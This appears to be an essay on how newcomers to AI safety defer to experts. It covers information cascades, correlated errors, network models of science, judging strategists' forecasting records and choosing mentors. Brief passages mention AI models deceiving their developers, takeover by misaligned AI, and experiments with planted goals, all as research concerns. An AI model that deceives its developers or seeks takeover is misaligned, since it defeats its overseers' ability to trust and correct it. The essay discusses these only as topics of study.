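So Chloe should join A. But she would also have joined A if her signal had favoured it, so Dan, who chooses next, learns nothing about her signal from her choice. He is in the same position she was, so he joins A whatever his signal, and so does everyone after him. Only two people's choices were needed to start this pattern, which is called an information cascade.

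If Ana and Ben had chosen different agendas, their choices would have cancelled out and Chloe would have been in Ana's position. The chance that choices keep cancelling out, so that no cascade has begun after ten people, is less than 0.1%. About 75% of cascades (0.595 / 0.79) settle on the better agenda and 25% on the worse one.

Everybody in the queue has behaved sensibly. A person late in the queue is right 75% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who relies only on their own signal. But if 21 people had voted according to their own signals, the majority would have been right about 97% of the time. Chloe could have helped the people behind her by openly following her own signal, but she would then have been right only 43% of the time instead of 57%.

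### Stating the signal

This happens because newcomers see only each other's choices. If Chloe joins A because that is the best choice for her, but mentions that her own reading pointed to B, Dan can count her signal along with the others. Once 21 people have shared their signals this way, the group can be right about 97% of the time.

*The problem of graceful deference*, by Benson-Tilsen, asks people to admit when they are deferring. In this model, that isn't quite enough. If Chloe says only that she joined A because Ana and Ben did, Dan knows to ignore her choice, but he still doesn't know what she found. He needs what Aird calls her independent impression.

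The order in which people speak also matters. Suppose a senior researcher who is right 71% of the time chooses first, and the newcomers after him would each be right 70% of the time on their own. Each newcomer should ignore her own signal and copy him, so they are all right 71% of the time. If he were right only 69% of the time, the next person would trust her own signal. The people after her could then use both his signal and hers, and would be right at least 78% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that a group may do better if its least informed members decide first, though they doubt that this would happen by itself. A mentor can easily arrange it in a meeting by asking the fellows to write down their answers before he gives his.

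A cascade contains only the information of the first few people, however many join it, so a little new information can overturn it. If newcomers' signals are right 75% of the time, they end up in the correct cascade 81% of the time. That rises to 86% if an average of one extra signal per thousand people becomes public, and to 98% with ten per thousand. Bikhchandani and colleagues give a possible real example involving 84 maize growers in a New Mexico village. None grew a new hybrid in 1945, but 60% did two years later because it yielded three times as much. By 1949 only 3% did, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse.

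### Twenty opinions that count as two

A cascade is an extreme case in which later people add nothing. More often, people mix other people's opinions with their own, and their errors become correlated. If *n* people's estimates have errors of the same typical size, and any two of those errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. This follows from the variance of an average, which is σ²/n for independent errors with variance σ² and σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n for correlated ones. For 20 researchers whose errors correlate at 0.5, the effective number is

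20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 1.9.

Recruiting more people barely helps, because the number cannot exceed 2 at that correlation. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 would raise the number to 6.9 without any new recruits.

It doesn't take much deference to produce a correlation of 0.5 between researchers' errors. Suppose that 20 researchers and one famous colleague make independent estimates, with errors of the same typical size. Each of the 20 then reports the average of her own estimate and the famous colleague's. This reduces her typical error by 29%. But all 20 reports now share the famous colleague's error, so averaging them can't cancel it out. The average of the reports has a typical error 2.3 times as large as the average of the 20 researchers' original estimates.

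Errors can also be correlated when nobody defers. Twenty people who learned about AI from the same introductory course may all have missed the same consideration. A high correlation between people's errors therefore doesn't prove deference, although the formula gives the same damage whatever the cause of the correlation.

### Dividing people among approaches

Even a field that agreed on the odds would have to decide how many people should work on each approach. Philosophers call this the division of cognitive labour. Suppose exactly one of two approaches is sound, and everyone agrees that it is approach A with a probability of 60% and approach B with a probability of 40%. Ten people working on the sound approach would succeed 80% of the time, and twenty people 90% of the time. If all twenty researchers work on A, the field's chance of success is

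0.6 × 0.9 = 54%.

If ten work on each, it is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 80%.

But a researcher who simply asks which approach is more likely to be right will choose A, and so will the other nineteen.

The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens studied whether rewards can solve this problem. According to Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), they compared ways of giving scientists credit and concluded that the present way gets the best results from science. In the example, if successful researchers share the credit equally, each of the twenty people on A can expect 2.7% of it (54% divided by 20). Ten who moved to B could expect 3.2% each (32% divided by 10). The desire for credit could therefore draw some people to the approach they think is less likely to work.

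This probably works less well in AI safety, where nobody may ever find out which approach deserves the credit. Fellows get their rewards earlier, often from people with their own research agendas. Someone may therefore have to deliberately spread researchers across approaches, as MATS did when it accepted fewer of the interpretability researchers who applied to mentor.

### When sharing results backfires

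Zollman's paper is about how much researchers should hear of each other's results. In his example, four medical researchers are comparing a new treatment with an old one they already understand. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two who think it is probably better try it. It is better, but both get disappointing results, which are 40% likely if the treatment is better and 60% likely if it is worse.

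The chance of two such results in a row is 16%. When all four researchers share these results, even the most optimistic one's estimate falls to 46%, so nobody tries the treatment again and nobody discovers the mistake. If she hadn't heard about the other researcher's result, her estimate would have stayed at about 56% and she would have run another experiment.

Zollman then simulated groups of different sizes, running each simulation 10,000 times. Groups in which each person saw only two neighbours' results settled on the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone saw everyone's results, but they took much longer. When only one person in a group was still trying the new treatment, a highly connected group was almost three times as likely as a less connected one to abandon it in the next round.

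He also found that a network in which people saw their two neighbours became less reliable when he added one central person whom everybody could see. This seems to be because of the extra connections, so it is not clearly a warning about famous researchers. When he tested every possible network of up to six people, the number of connections predicted failure, and it didn't matter whether some people had many more connections than others.

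The researchers in this model share evidence and weigh it correctly, without deferring to anyone, but they still go wrong because they stop testing a treatment once they think it is worse. In the cascade model, people get their signals whatever they believe, so sharing more information helps. But most research agendas produce evidence only if someone works on them, so a field can share everything it knows and still abandon a good idea too early.

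Later work showed that seeing fewer results makes a group more accurate only under fairly narrow conditions. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, point out that Zollman's old treatment succeeded 50% of the time and his new one 50.1%. They reran his simulations with success rates of up to 70% for the better treatment, groups of 4 to 100 people, and 1 to 6,000 trials per person in each round. Seeing fewer results helped only when the group was small, each round produced little data, and the treatments were almost equally good. Otherwise it only slowed people down.

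Rosenstock and colleagues add that a group facing a hard question can also do better without its members communicating less. For example, a funder could pay someone to keep working on an unpopular approach for another year while everyone goes on publishing.

### What happens after a star scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) provides evidence from real science. It studies 452 eminent life scientists in the United States who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, half of them aged 61 or younger. These scientists had recently worked in 3,076 small subfields, each made up of papers that a search algorithm judged close in content to one of the scientist's own. The study compares these with 31,142 similar subfields of eminent scientists who were still alive. It measures the effect of a death as how much more a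 subfield changed afterwards than the comparison subfields did over the same years.

After a star died, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, and everyone else published 8.6% more. After five years, the increase had made up for the decline. The estimates imply that the increase was largest among the most cited papers, at about 38% for the top 1%, with no clear change for the bottom quarter. Most of the new authors were established scientists who had hardly worked in the subfield before, so the increase didn't simply come from the star's old rivals taking over.

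The stars don't seem to have kept these people out deliberately. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on the government panels that assess grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to challenge someone so eminent. The increase was larger where the star had been cited more, which supports this. It tended to be smaller where the star's collaborators had more influence over grants and journals, but not all of those differences were statistically significant.

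This isn't direct evidence that stars make a field less accurate, because citations measure influence rather than truth. The new papers mostly applied newer ideas to the subfield's usual questions, and there was little sign that they overturned existing beliefs. The researchers who wrote them also published no more in total than before, so other subfields lost the work that these gained. In an earlier draft, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to keep their position "a bit too long". In the published version, they say more cautiously that the effect on society is unclear, and that control by a few people may even help a young field by giving it shared assumptions to build on.

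AI safety is a young field, so that exception may apply to it. Even so, the study points to a problem that surveys of deference would miss. Someone who doubts a famous researcher's agenda may work on something else rather than follow it or argue against it.

### Reasons to follow anyway

Independence has drawbacks too. In the example with two approaches, ten people working on either one had a good chance of success. If the same twenty people had each worked alone on their own idea, they might have achieved nothing, because many projects need a team that follows one plan.

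Newcomers who think for themselves may also share basic mistakes, as MATS warned. A mentor who has made one of those mistakes can quickly warn them all about it, which makes each newcomer more accurate and leaves the group with fewer errors in common.

Zollman's sparsely connected groups were more reliable partly because they took longer to settle on an answer. Researchers who expect AGI within five years may reasonably prefer a quicker answer that is a little more likely to be wrong.

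The effect of copying on accuracy also depends on how much better the leader is than the others. In the cascade model, if the researcher who chooses first is right 90% of the time, so is everyone who copies him, compared with 75% in a cascade without him. Matching that 90% by majority vote would take nine independent newcomers, each right 70% of the time. The group loses the most accuracy when the person everyone copies is only slightly better than they are, as with the researcher who was right 71% of the time.

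### How well the models fit AI safety

Newcomers to AI safety often see what people chose but not why. They can tell that hundreds of researchers work on interpretability, but not how many of those researchers had doubts, or joined because a good mentor had an opening. The cascade model fits quite well in this respect. But people in the field also publish long arguments for their views, and a newcomer who reads them learns much more than people in the model can.

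The model also gives people only two options. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that when people can choose from a continuous range, the group generally reaches the right answer, because each choice reveals something about the person's own evidence. Someone who hears a forecast of 2032 and answers 2034 shows that her own evidence pointed to a later date. Cascades should therefore be a greater danger when people choose an agenda than when they estimate a date, unless they repeat a famous forecast.

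The model is probably too optimistic in two ways. Its newcomers know that most of the people ahead of them were copying, so watching the others should leave even the five-hundredth only 75% sure that the popular agenda is better. A real newcomer who sees 500 people agree will probably be much surer. The model also leaves out jobs, grants and the wish to fit in. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that conformity based on rewards and punishments gets stronger as more people join, whereas a cascade stays easy to break.

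Breaking a cascade requires new public evidence, and AI safety gets much more of it on some questions than on others. People learn something about timelines from every new AI system. Evidence about whether a government would halt a dangerous project may not arrive for years, so a mistaken consensus on that question could last a long time.

Zollman's result depends on small groups, little data and alternatives that are hard to tell apart. These conditions fit AI strategy better than most sciences, although the researchers in his model could count their successes and AI strategists can't. They fit work on probes poorly, because a clear result may take a day, and a fellow who avoided other teams' results would mostly slow herself down. When the question is whether companies will act on those results, she would help the field more by writing down her own guess before asking her mentor for his.

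## How to recognise strategic judgement and weigh it against research taste

A LessWrong moderator who recommended Nanda's post said it left open the important question of how to judge a strategist. The moderator added that people who have shown some strategic skill often have their own plans to promote, so listeners can't simply take their word. Nanda replied that he didn't have a great method, but that he looks for people who have made correct predictions that weren't obvious, and for people with a coherent picture of the world that seems to predict things well.

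Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, suggested an easier first step, which is to ask people whether they try hard to have good strategic views. Many will say they don't. Asking could save a newcomer from planning a career around a casual remark, though it can't show which of the people who try have succeeded.

### Signs of a good strategist

Nanda gives extra credit to people, including Shlegeris and Olah, whose views on a subject he knows well, such as interpretability, first seemed ridiculous to him and later convinced him. Someone who reaches such a view before Nanda does probably isn't repeating what everybody thinks. But it is easy to forget the views that never stopped seeming ridiculous. If one outlandish claim in twenty turns out to be right, a person who makes twenty unrelated ones has a 64% chance of being right at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). Being right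 about interpretability is also better evidence of research taste than of insight into governments.

hyperion, the commenter who works on AI policy, looks for people who noticed a neglected problem years before it became important. Nanda asked whether this was just a special case of a good forecasting record. hyperion agreed, but pointed out that the usual ways of scoring forecasters don't capture it.

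Being early to an idea can also be a misleading sign of good judgement. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, made this point after publishing *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), an essay about how far to trust Yudkowsky's predictions. He wrote that the first person to take the COVID-19 lab leak theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge now of whether it's true. People can be early because they read the evidence well, or because they become confident before there is much evidence. They may also grow attached to an idea they discovered. Garfinkel sees a better sign of openness in Karnofsky, who was publicly rather dismissive of the danger from AI, then changed his mind and wrote an analysis of why he had been wrong.

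Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, discussed coherence at length under Garfinkel's essay. Ngo values coherent views because the largest successes often need them, and because events can refute a coherent view more easily than a vague one. Shah thought coherence was a good way to tell experts from the general public, and guessed that it rated 7 out of 10 as a guide to how much good someone will do. Among the experts whom anyone would consider following, his guess was only 2 out of 10, because nearly all of them already have coherent views, so coherence does little to help anyone choose between them.

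The last sign is political influence. hyperion associates strategic skill with people who have reached senior government posts, or who helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI or the US chip export limits. Nanda objected that plenty of very influential politicians have been incompetent in other ways, and hyperion replied that the sign works better for their advisers. Someone who gets a rule adopted has at least shown some understanding of how governments behave, which Nanda thinks a strategist needs. But getting a rule adopted doesn't show whether it makes AI safer, and people also gain influence through luck, money and friends.

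hyperion also described something close to a practical test. In 2025 the transcript of a group chat about military strikes in Yemen leaked to the press. hyperion thinks a person with a good sense of politics could read it and immediately write two pages on the likely balance of power among the participants. An employer could set this as an exercise, but would need somebody who already understands those people to mark it.

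### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky has been making public predictions about technology since at least 1999, so his career is a good test of how much a track record can tell us. In 2022 he began saying publicly that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few per cent, thought that some people were more frightened than they needed to be because they trusted Yudkowsky. He recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, but argued that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates of the danger more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time on the subject.

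He gave six examples. Two are predictions that clearly failed:

- In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, would arrive by 2010 at the latest. He expected it to destroy humanity unless someone built a superintelligent AI first.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010.

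Three others are more disputable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement using deep insights and little computing power to build an AI that could improve itself and transform the world very quickly. Hanson put more emphasis on computing power and data, which have been central to AI's progress since. (Hanson also made a mistake in praising Cyc, a project that now looks like a dead end.) Garfinkel also thinks Yudkowsky treated his early arguments for the danger as nearly decisive when they had large gaps, and relied too heavily on mathematical results about how perfectly consistent agents behave. The sixth example is that Garfinkel couldn't find Yudkowsky taking this record into account when making new predictions.

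Garfinkel himself called the examples cherry-picked and said that a complete review would make Yudkowsky look better. This didn't satisfy his critics. One was confident they could write a more damaging list about any other central figure in effective altruism. The same critic compared the nanotechnology prediction to a silly school essay, and noted that Yudkowsky had disowned everything he wrote before 2002 and had labelled the 2001 forecast "only a guess". Another reader answered that people can't remove a bad prediction from their record by disowning it. The critic replied that it still matters whether they have learned from it.

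Garfinkel didn't accept the comparison with a school essay. Few people that age conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade, then help found an organisation and spend years acting on that belief. The old prediction also closely resembles Yudkowsky's current one about AI.

That is a fair answer about the nanotechnology prediction, but the list still can't show how often Yudkowsky makes confident mistakes, or whether he makes them more often than others do. If one forecaster made 100 bold predictions and another made 12, and each got six badly wrong, a critic could write the same six-item list about either of them. Garfinkel later explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, come away with a worse impression of Yudkowsky's record than he had expected, and used the cases that came to mind. Those cases are good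 evidence that Yudkowsky can be very confident and wrong, but Garfinkel conceded that he had not properly defended his claim about how much weight Yudkowsky's views deserve.

Ngo objected that most people in the field have no embarrassing record because they have never made a large claim, and he thinks anyone who breaks new ground will fail sometimes. He would defer more to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views than to almost anyone else's, while allowing for overconfidence. He also warned that judging people by their records favours those who adjust their estimates towards everyone else's before announcing them. Newcomers who then follow those people are deferring to people who are themselves deferring. Anyone comparing two forecasters should therefore find out whether each is reporting an independent impression.

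Garfinkel replied that being unusually original doesn't make someone's probabilities unusually reliable. Ngo thought exact probabilities rarely change a decision, but Shah disagreed and gave an example about funding. Suppose a funder believes there is a 99.99% chance that AI will destroy humanity whatever happens in biology. Preventing a deadly pandemic then makes a lasting difference in only one future out of 10,000. For a funder who puts the chance at 50%, it makes a difference in one future out of two. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure second-hand, and Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95%. Even at 95%, the first funder would value the work on pandemics a tenth as much as the second.

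Both men seem right, but about different decisions. A newcomer choosing what to read should probably give a lot of weight to people who have been first to important ideas, since missing a good idea is worse than spending an afternoon on a bad one. Someone dividing a budget between dangers needs numerical estimates, and should prefer people whose past estimates have proved accurate.

### What forecasting records show

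Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project made their predictions unusually easy to check. Their scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI's progress up to the end of 2027 and gives many figures. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It scores each quantity by its pace, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

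Overall, the quantities moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, rose especially slowly. In the scenario, they rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so they made less than a fifth of the predicted gain. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the graders averaged within each category first to stop that subject from dominating. Averaging all 15 equally would have given a pace of 75%, and the median was 84%. The graders' choice is sensible because they care more about what AI can do than about how many chips it uses. But they were grading their own work, and a less honest group could have picked a more flattering figure.

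A mistake in a graph made one result even harder to interpret. The length of programming task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained the error. Predictions in words can be harder still to interpret. One reader complained that the scenario had companies updating their models "frequently", with no indication of how often.

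The graders then used the 65% to adjust their dates. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. January 2027 is 21 months after April 2025. Dividing 21 by 0.65 gives about 32 months, which moves the start of this transition to the end of 2027. The same calculation moves its end to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

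This is a reasonable way to correct the pace of a forecast, but it assumes the forecast's sequence of events is right. Programming scores and revenue from 2025 can't show that automating programming leads to superintelligence within a year or two, and they are even weaker evidence about which safety research would help.

Other forecasters have had mixed results too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which people forecast the year's AI developments. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also expected the leading companies to earn only about half of what they did. Because these errors ran in opposite directions, a newcomer who looked at either result alone would misjudge the group's bias.

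Two years after *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that expected AGI by 2027, many of its larger claims are still open. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's major predictions, rating three as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as undecided. The wrong one was that open-source models would fade, which the scorecard treats as important to the essay's central argument about geopolitics. Counting hits and misses would hide that importance. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which is worth copying.

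A short record can't separate good forecasters from lucky ones. Suppose a typical forecaster gets 60% of yes-or-no questions of a certain kind right, and a better one gets 70%. It would take about 140 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the better forecaster's advantage, with a 5% risk of mistaking a typical forecaster for a better one. Few people have made that many checkable predictions about AI strategy.

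More predictions won't help if rival theories agree about the near future. Yudkowsky has said this about his long disagreement with Christiano. By his account, he expects life to go on much as usual until things suddenly end, while Christiano expects smooth growth throughout, and both would forecast next year by extending current trends. If each gives the same result a 90% chance and it happens, the result doesn't show which of them is right about the decade.

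A strategist can at least predict things closer to strategy than test scores, such as whether a company will delay a product after a worrying safety result, or whether a government will enforce a new rule against a large company. Such questions often have answers within a year or two. A run of accurate predictions would be evidence that she understands these institutions, though they might behave differently when the stakes are much higher.

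### How far experts disagree

Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean interviewed 17 people in AI safety about the big strategic questions, asking them to give their own views as much as possible. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), he reports more opposition to the standard views than he had expected. Seven people thought the first human-level AI would resemble the language models of the time with some improvements, and four thought it would be quite different. Seven believed to some degree that a takeover by misaligned AI was the main danger, and two explicitly rejected this. Six were excited about mechanistic interpretability, and two were against it.

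People who agreed on a danger could still disagree about the remedy. Evan Hubinger thought only interpretability could rule out that a model was deceiving its developers. Cotra wanted relatively more work on testing how models behave from the outside, which she thought might provide up to 85% of what was needed. She thought interpretability could in principle provide all of it, but it wasn't yet making progress and there might not be time to wait for it.

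McLean's numbers are rough because he chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions, nobody from MIRI was available, and someone who didn't mention a view may still have held it. AI has also changed a great deal since then. But even close colleagues still disagree. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland work on the same forecasting model at the AI Futures Project, yet in early 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for AI to fully automate programming was 2029, while Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

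Nanda draws a simple conclusion from disagreement like this: the people who seem competent can't all be very reliable. When experts give incompatible answers, the share who are right can't be larger than the largest group. For the first of McLean's questions, that is 7 out of 11, or 64%, and if the smaller group is right it is only 36%. The limit gets tighter when someone has to be right about several things at once. Suppose the three splits above were on yes-or-no questions and people's answers to them were unrelated. Then the share who could be right on all three would be at most

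7/11 × 7/9 × 6/8 = 37%.

Real answers are probably related, since someone who worries about deceptive AI has more reason to want interpretability. The true limit could therefore be higher, but no higher than 64%. A strategic view also usually contains more than three judgements.

Being a respected expert therefore can't be enough to make somebody's whole picture likely to be right. One person in the minority may still have understood everything, but a newcomer needs some further reason to pick that person out.

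### How people learn research taste

Research taste is easier to judge than strategic judgement, because a researcher often finds out within days whether she picked the right experiment. A fellow might make 50 small decisions about experiments in ten weeks and see how most of them turn out. She chooses perhaps one problem in that time, and the fellowship may end before she knows whether it was a good one.

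A good mentor can shorten the wait for feedback. Before a meeting, the fellow can write down which of three experiments she would run and what she expects from each, then hear the mentor's choice and reasons the same day. She risks learning to predict her mentor instead of the experiments, so she should also record who turned out to be right. If he is usually right about experiments and she can see why, she has good grounds to trust his research taste without having to accept his views on governments.

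She can look for the same thing before she applies by asking former fellows what the mentor told them to stop doing, and whether he was right. A list of papers doesn't show the projects he should have dropped in the first month. She can also look at his former fellows' later work, especially if they moved to other topics, because it suggests whether he taught them something general.

Learning to do research can help people judge strategists. As Shlegeris pointed out, someone who knows a field well can often tell when another person doesn't know what they are talking about. A fellow who understands probes can dismiss a strategist whose plan requires probes to do something impossible, but she will have more trouble spotting a mistake about politics.

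### Choosing between two mentors

Suppose a fellow has offers from two mentors. Maria's group produces three useful results a year in a research direction that has a 20% chance of mattering when AGI comes. Jonas's produces one a year, in a direction with a 50% chance. If the results are equally valuable whenever the direction matters, the expected number of results that matter each year is

Maria: 3 × 0.20 = 0.6

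Jonas: 1 × 0.50 = 0.5.

Maria comes out slightly ahead because she is three times as productive as Jonas, and his direction is only two and a half times as likely to matter as hers. If her direction had a 10% chance of mattering, her score would fall to 0.3 and Jonas would be the clear choice.

Doubt about the percentages can matter a lot or not at all, depending on what kind of doubt it is. If the fellow thinks that Maria's 20% could equally well be 5% or 35%, the average is still 20% and the comparison doesn't change. But she may doubt whether anyone can tell promising directions from unpromising ones. In that case she should move both figures towards the typical chance for a research direction. If that is 30%, the result depends on how far she trusts the original estimates:

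| Weight on the estimates | Maria's direction | Jonas's direction | Maria | Jonas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 20% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Half | 25% | 40% | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| None | 30% | 30% | 0.90 | 0.30 |

If a newcomer heeds Nanda's warning and accepts that prominent researchers are poor strategists, she has less reason to believe what Maria says about governments. But she has more reason to work with Maria, because the less she trusts strategic judgements, the more she should care about a mentor's research.

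The source of the estimates also matters. If Jonas supplied the 50% himself, the fellow should probably lower it, since people tend to think well of their own work. If several people outside both groups made the estimates independently, and had good records on similar questions, she could reasonably use them with little adjustment.

Skills that carry over favour Maria even more. Suppose the fellow spends one year with either mentor and the next four in the direction with the 50% chance. After a year with Jonas she produces one useful result a year, so over five years she can expect 0.5 + 4 × 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 results that matter. After a year with Maria she could produce three a year in Maria's direction, but only a fraction *f* of that ability survives the move. She can then expect

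0.6 + 4 × 3*f* × 0.5 = 0.6 + 6*f*.

This is more than 2.5 if *f* is above 0.32, so Maria is the better choice if at least about a third of what the fellow learns is useful elsewhere. Nanda's team reported that its skills carried over well when it changed direction in 2025, which suggests that the fraction can be higher than this, at least for moves within interpretability. Much less might carry over in a move from interpretability to policy.

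The fellow has to be willing to leave, though. Suppose half her ability would carry over to a new direction, and Maria's direction really has only a 10% chance of mattering. If she leaves after a year, she can expect 3.3 results that matter, compared with 1.5 if she stays for all five years. Leaving therefore makes a bigger difference than her initial choice between the two mentors. Copying Maria's strategic views would do the most harm here, because it would take away the fellow's reason to leave.

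The example counts a group's whole output as the fellow's, though Maria may have ten fellows and little time for any of them. It also leaves out whoever would otherwise have taken the place. The numbers of results differ only threefold, while the chances that two directions matter could easily differ by a factor of ten or more. If someone had good evidence of such a difference, the fellow should choose the direction first.

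### Who should choose the direction

The example supports choosing a mentor mainly for his research taste and choosing the research direction by other means. The fellow follows her mentor on which experiment to run, and forms her view of the larger questions by listening to several people who disagree. In practice, mentors usually set the direction as well as teaching taste. She may have no say over the direction until she looks for her next job, so that is the best time to decide which direction to pursue.

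Ngo told McLean that he mostly tries not to invent a theory of change for basic scientific work, because understanding a problem helps in ways nobody can predict. A handful of McLean's interviewees also thought the field spends too much time on theories of change. If they are right, research taste matters more, and putting percentages on research directions isn't worth much effort. But discoveries can also help companies build more powerful AI, so someone has to make a strategic judgement about whether the research is worthwhile. Cotra accepted that a lot of useful safety research would help them to some extent, but still thought it worthwhile if it greatly improved people's ability to understand and control AI systems.

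A second possibility is to train or hire strategists separately. This makes sense if strategy takes different abilities from research, and it would free researchers from answering questions outside their subject. However, whoever hires the strategists still needs to recognise a good one, which is the original problem. If the field treated one office as its official source of strategy, everyone could also end up sharing that office's mistakes.

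An employer could reduce both problems by hiring several people from different backgrounds and asking each, before they talk to one another, to write down a view and some predictions that can soon be checked. It could also start them on less ambitious work. Ngo praised Epoch for solid basic research, and thought some of Open Philanthropy's reports were too high-level to be reliable. Others can check a careful estimate of how fast computing power is growing, and use it in strategies that the person who made it would not have thought of.

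Unlike a single fellow, a funder can back several directions at once. Ngo suggests treating different experts' outlooks a bit like parties in a parliament. Each outlook gets influence according to how well its past advice would have worked, and that influence goes towards the decisions that matter most under that outlook. He thinks this is better than averaging the experts' answers to each question. If one expert wants a ten-year theoretical programme because they think AGI is far away, and another wants tools ready in two years because they think it is close, a six-year programme might be useless to both. Funding one project of each kind gives the field something useful whichever expert is right.

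Shah pointed out that a funder who spreads bets still has to decide how much influence each expert's outlook gets. Cutting one expert's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the budget. Spreading bets therefore makes it less important to identify the best strategist, but funders still have to judge strategists. They also need some researchers who really believe in each approach, and Ngo is most excited about people who act on strong views of their own. He would use deference much more for dividing money than for deciding what each person should work on.

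### When AI does more of the research

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that AI was helping a lot with programming but less with other parts of AI research. OpenAI said in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities. If AI takes over more of the experiments while people still choose the direction, that choice may matter more, though not simply because research gets faster. If AI made both of the fellow's possible mentors ten times as productive, Maria would still be ahead, with 6 results that matter each year to Jonas's 5.

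The choice of direction becomes more important if AI removes Maria's advantage. Suppose AI systems run experiments so well that each group can produce 30 useful results a year. On average, 6 of Maria's results would matter and 15 of Jonas's. Her taste would no longer make up for a less promising direction. David Krueger made a related point to McLean. He thought AI development in general was seriously held back by how few decisions people can make in a day. When experiments take less effort, those decisions make up a larger part of the work.

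Faster experiments would also make some directions easier to compare. A group could test many kinds of model in a week to see whether goals that researchers plant resemble natural ones, and drop the approach if the planted goals don't. A mistaken first choice would waste less time. But experiments on models won't settle whether a company would delay a profitable product because of what researchers found. For choices that depend on this, AI could make the research much faster without giving anyone a better reason to choose one direction over another.

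People may eventually ask AI systems to make the strategic choices too. Developers can train a system to pick good experiments by letting it run them and see the results. They can't train it in strategy the same way, because there are no past cases in which AGI arrived and a safety plan succeeded or failed. A system could still give useful strategic advice if it had read more about governments and companies than any researcher has, or reasoned more carefully. But a good record on experiments would be no more reason to trust its strategic advice than it is to trust a researcher's.
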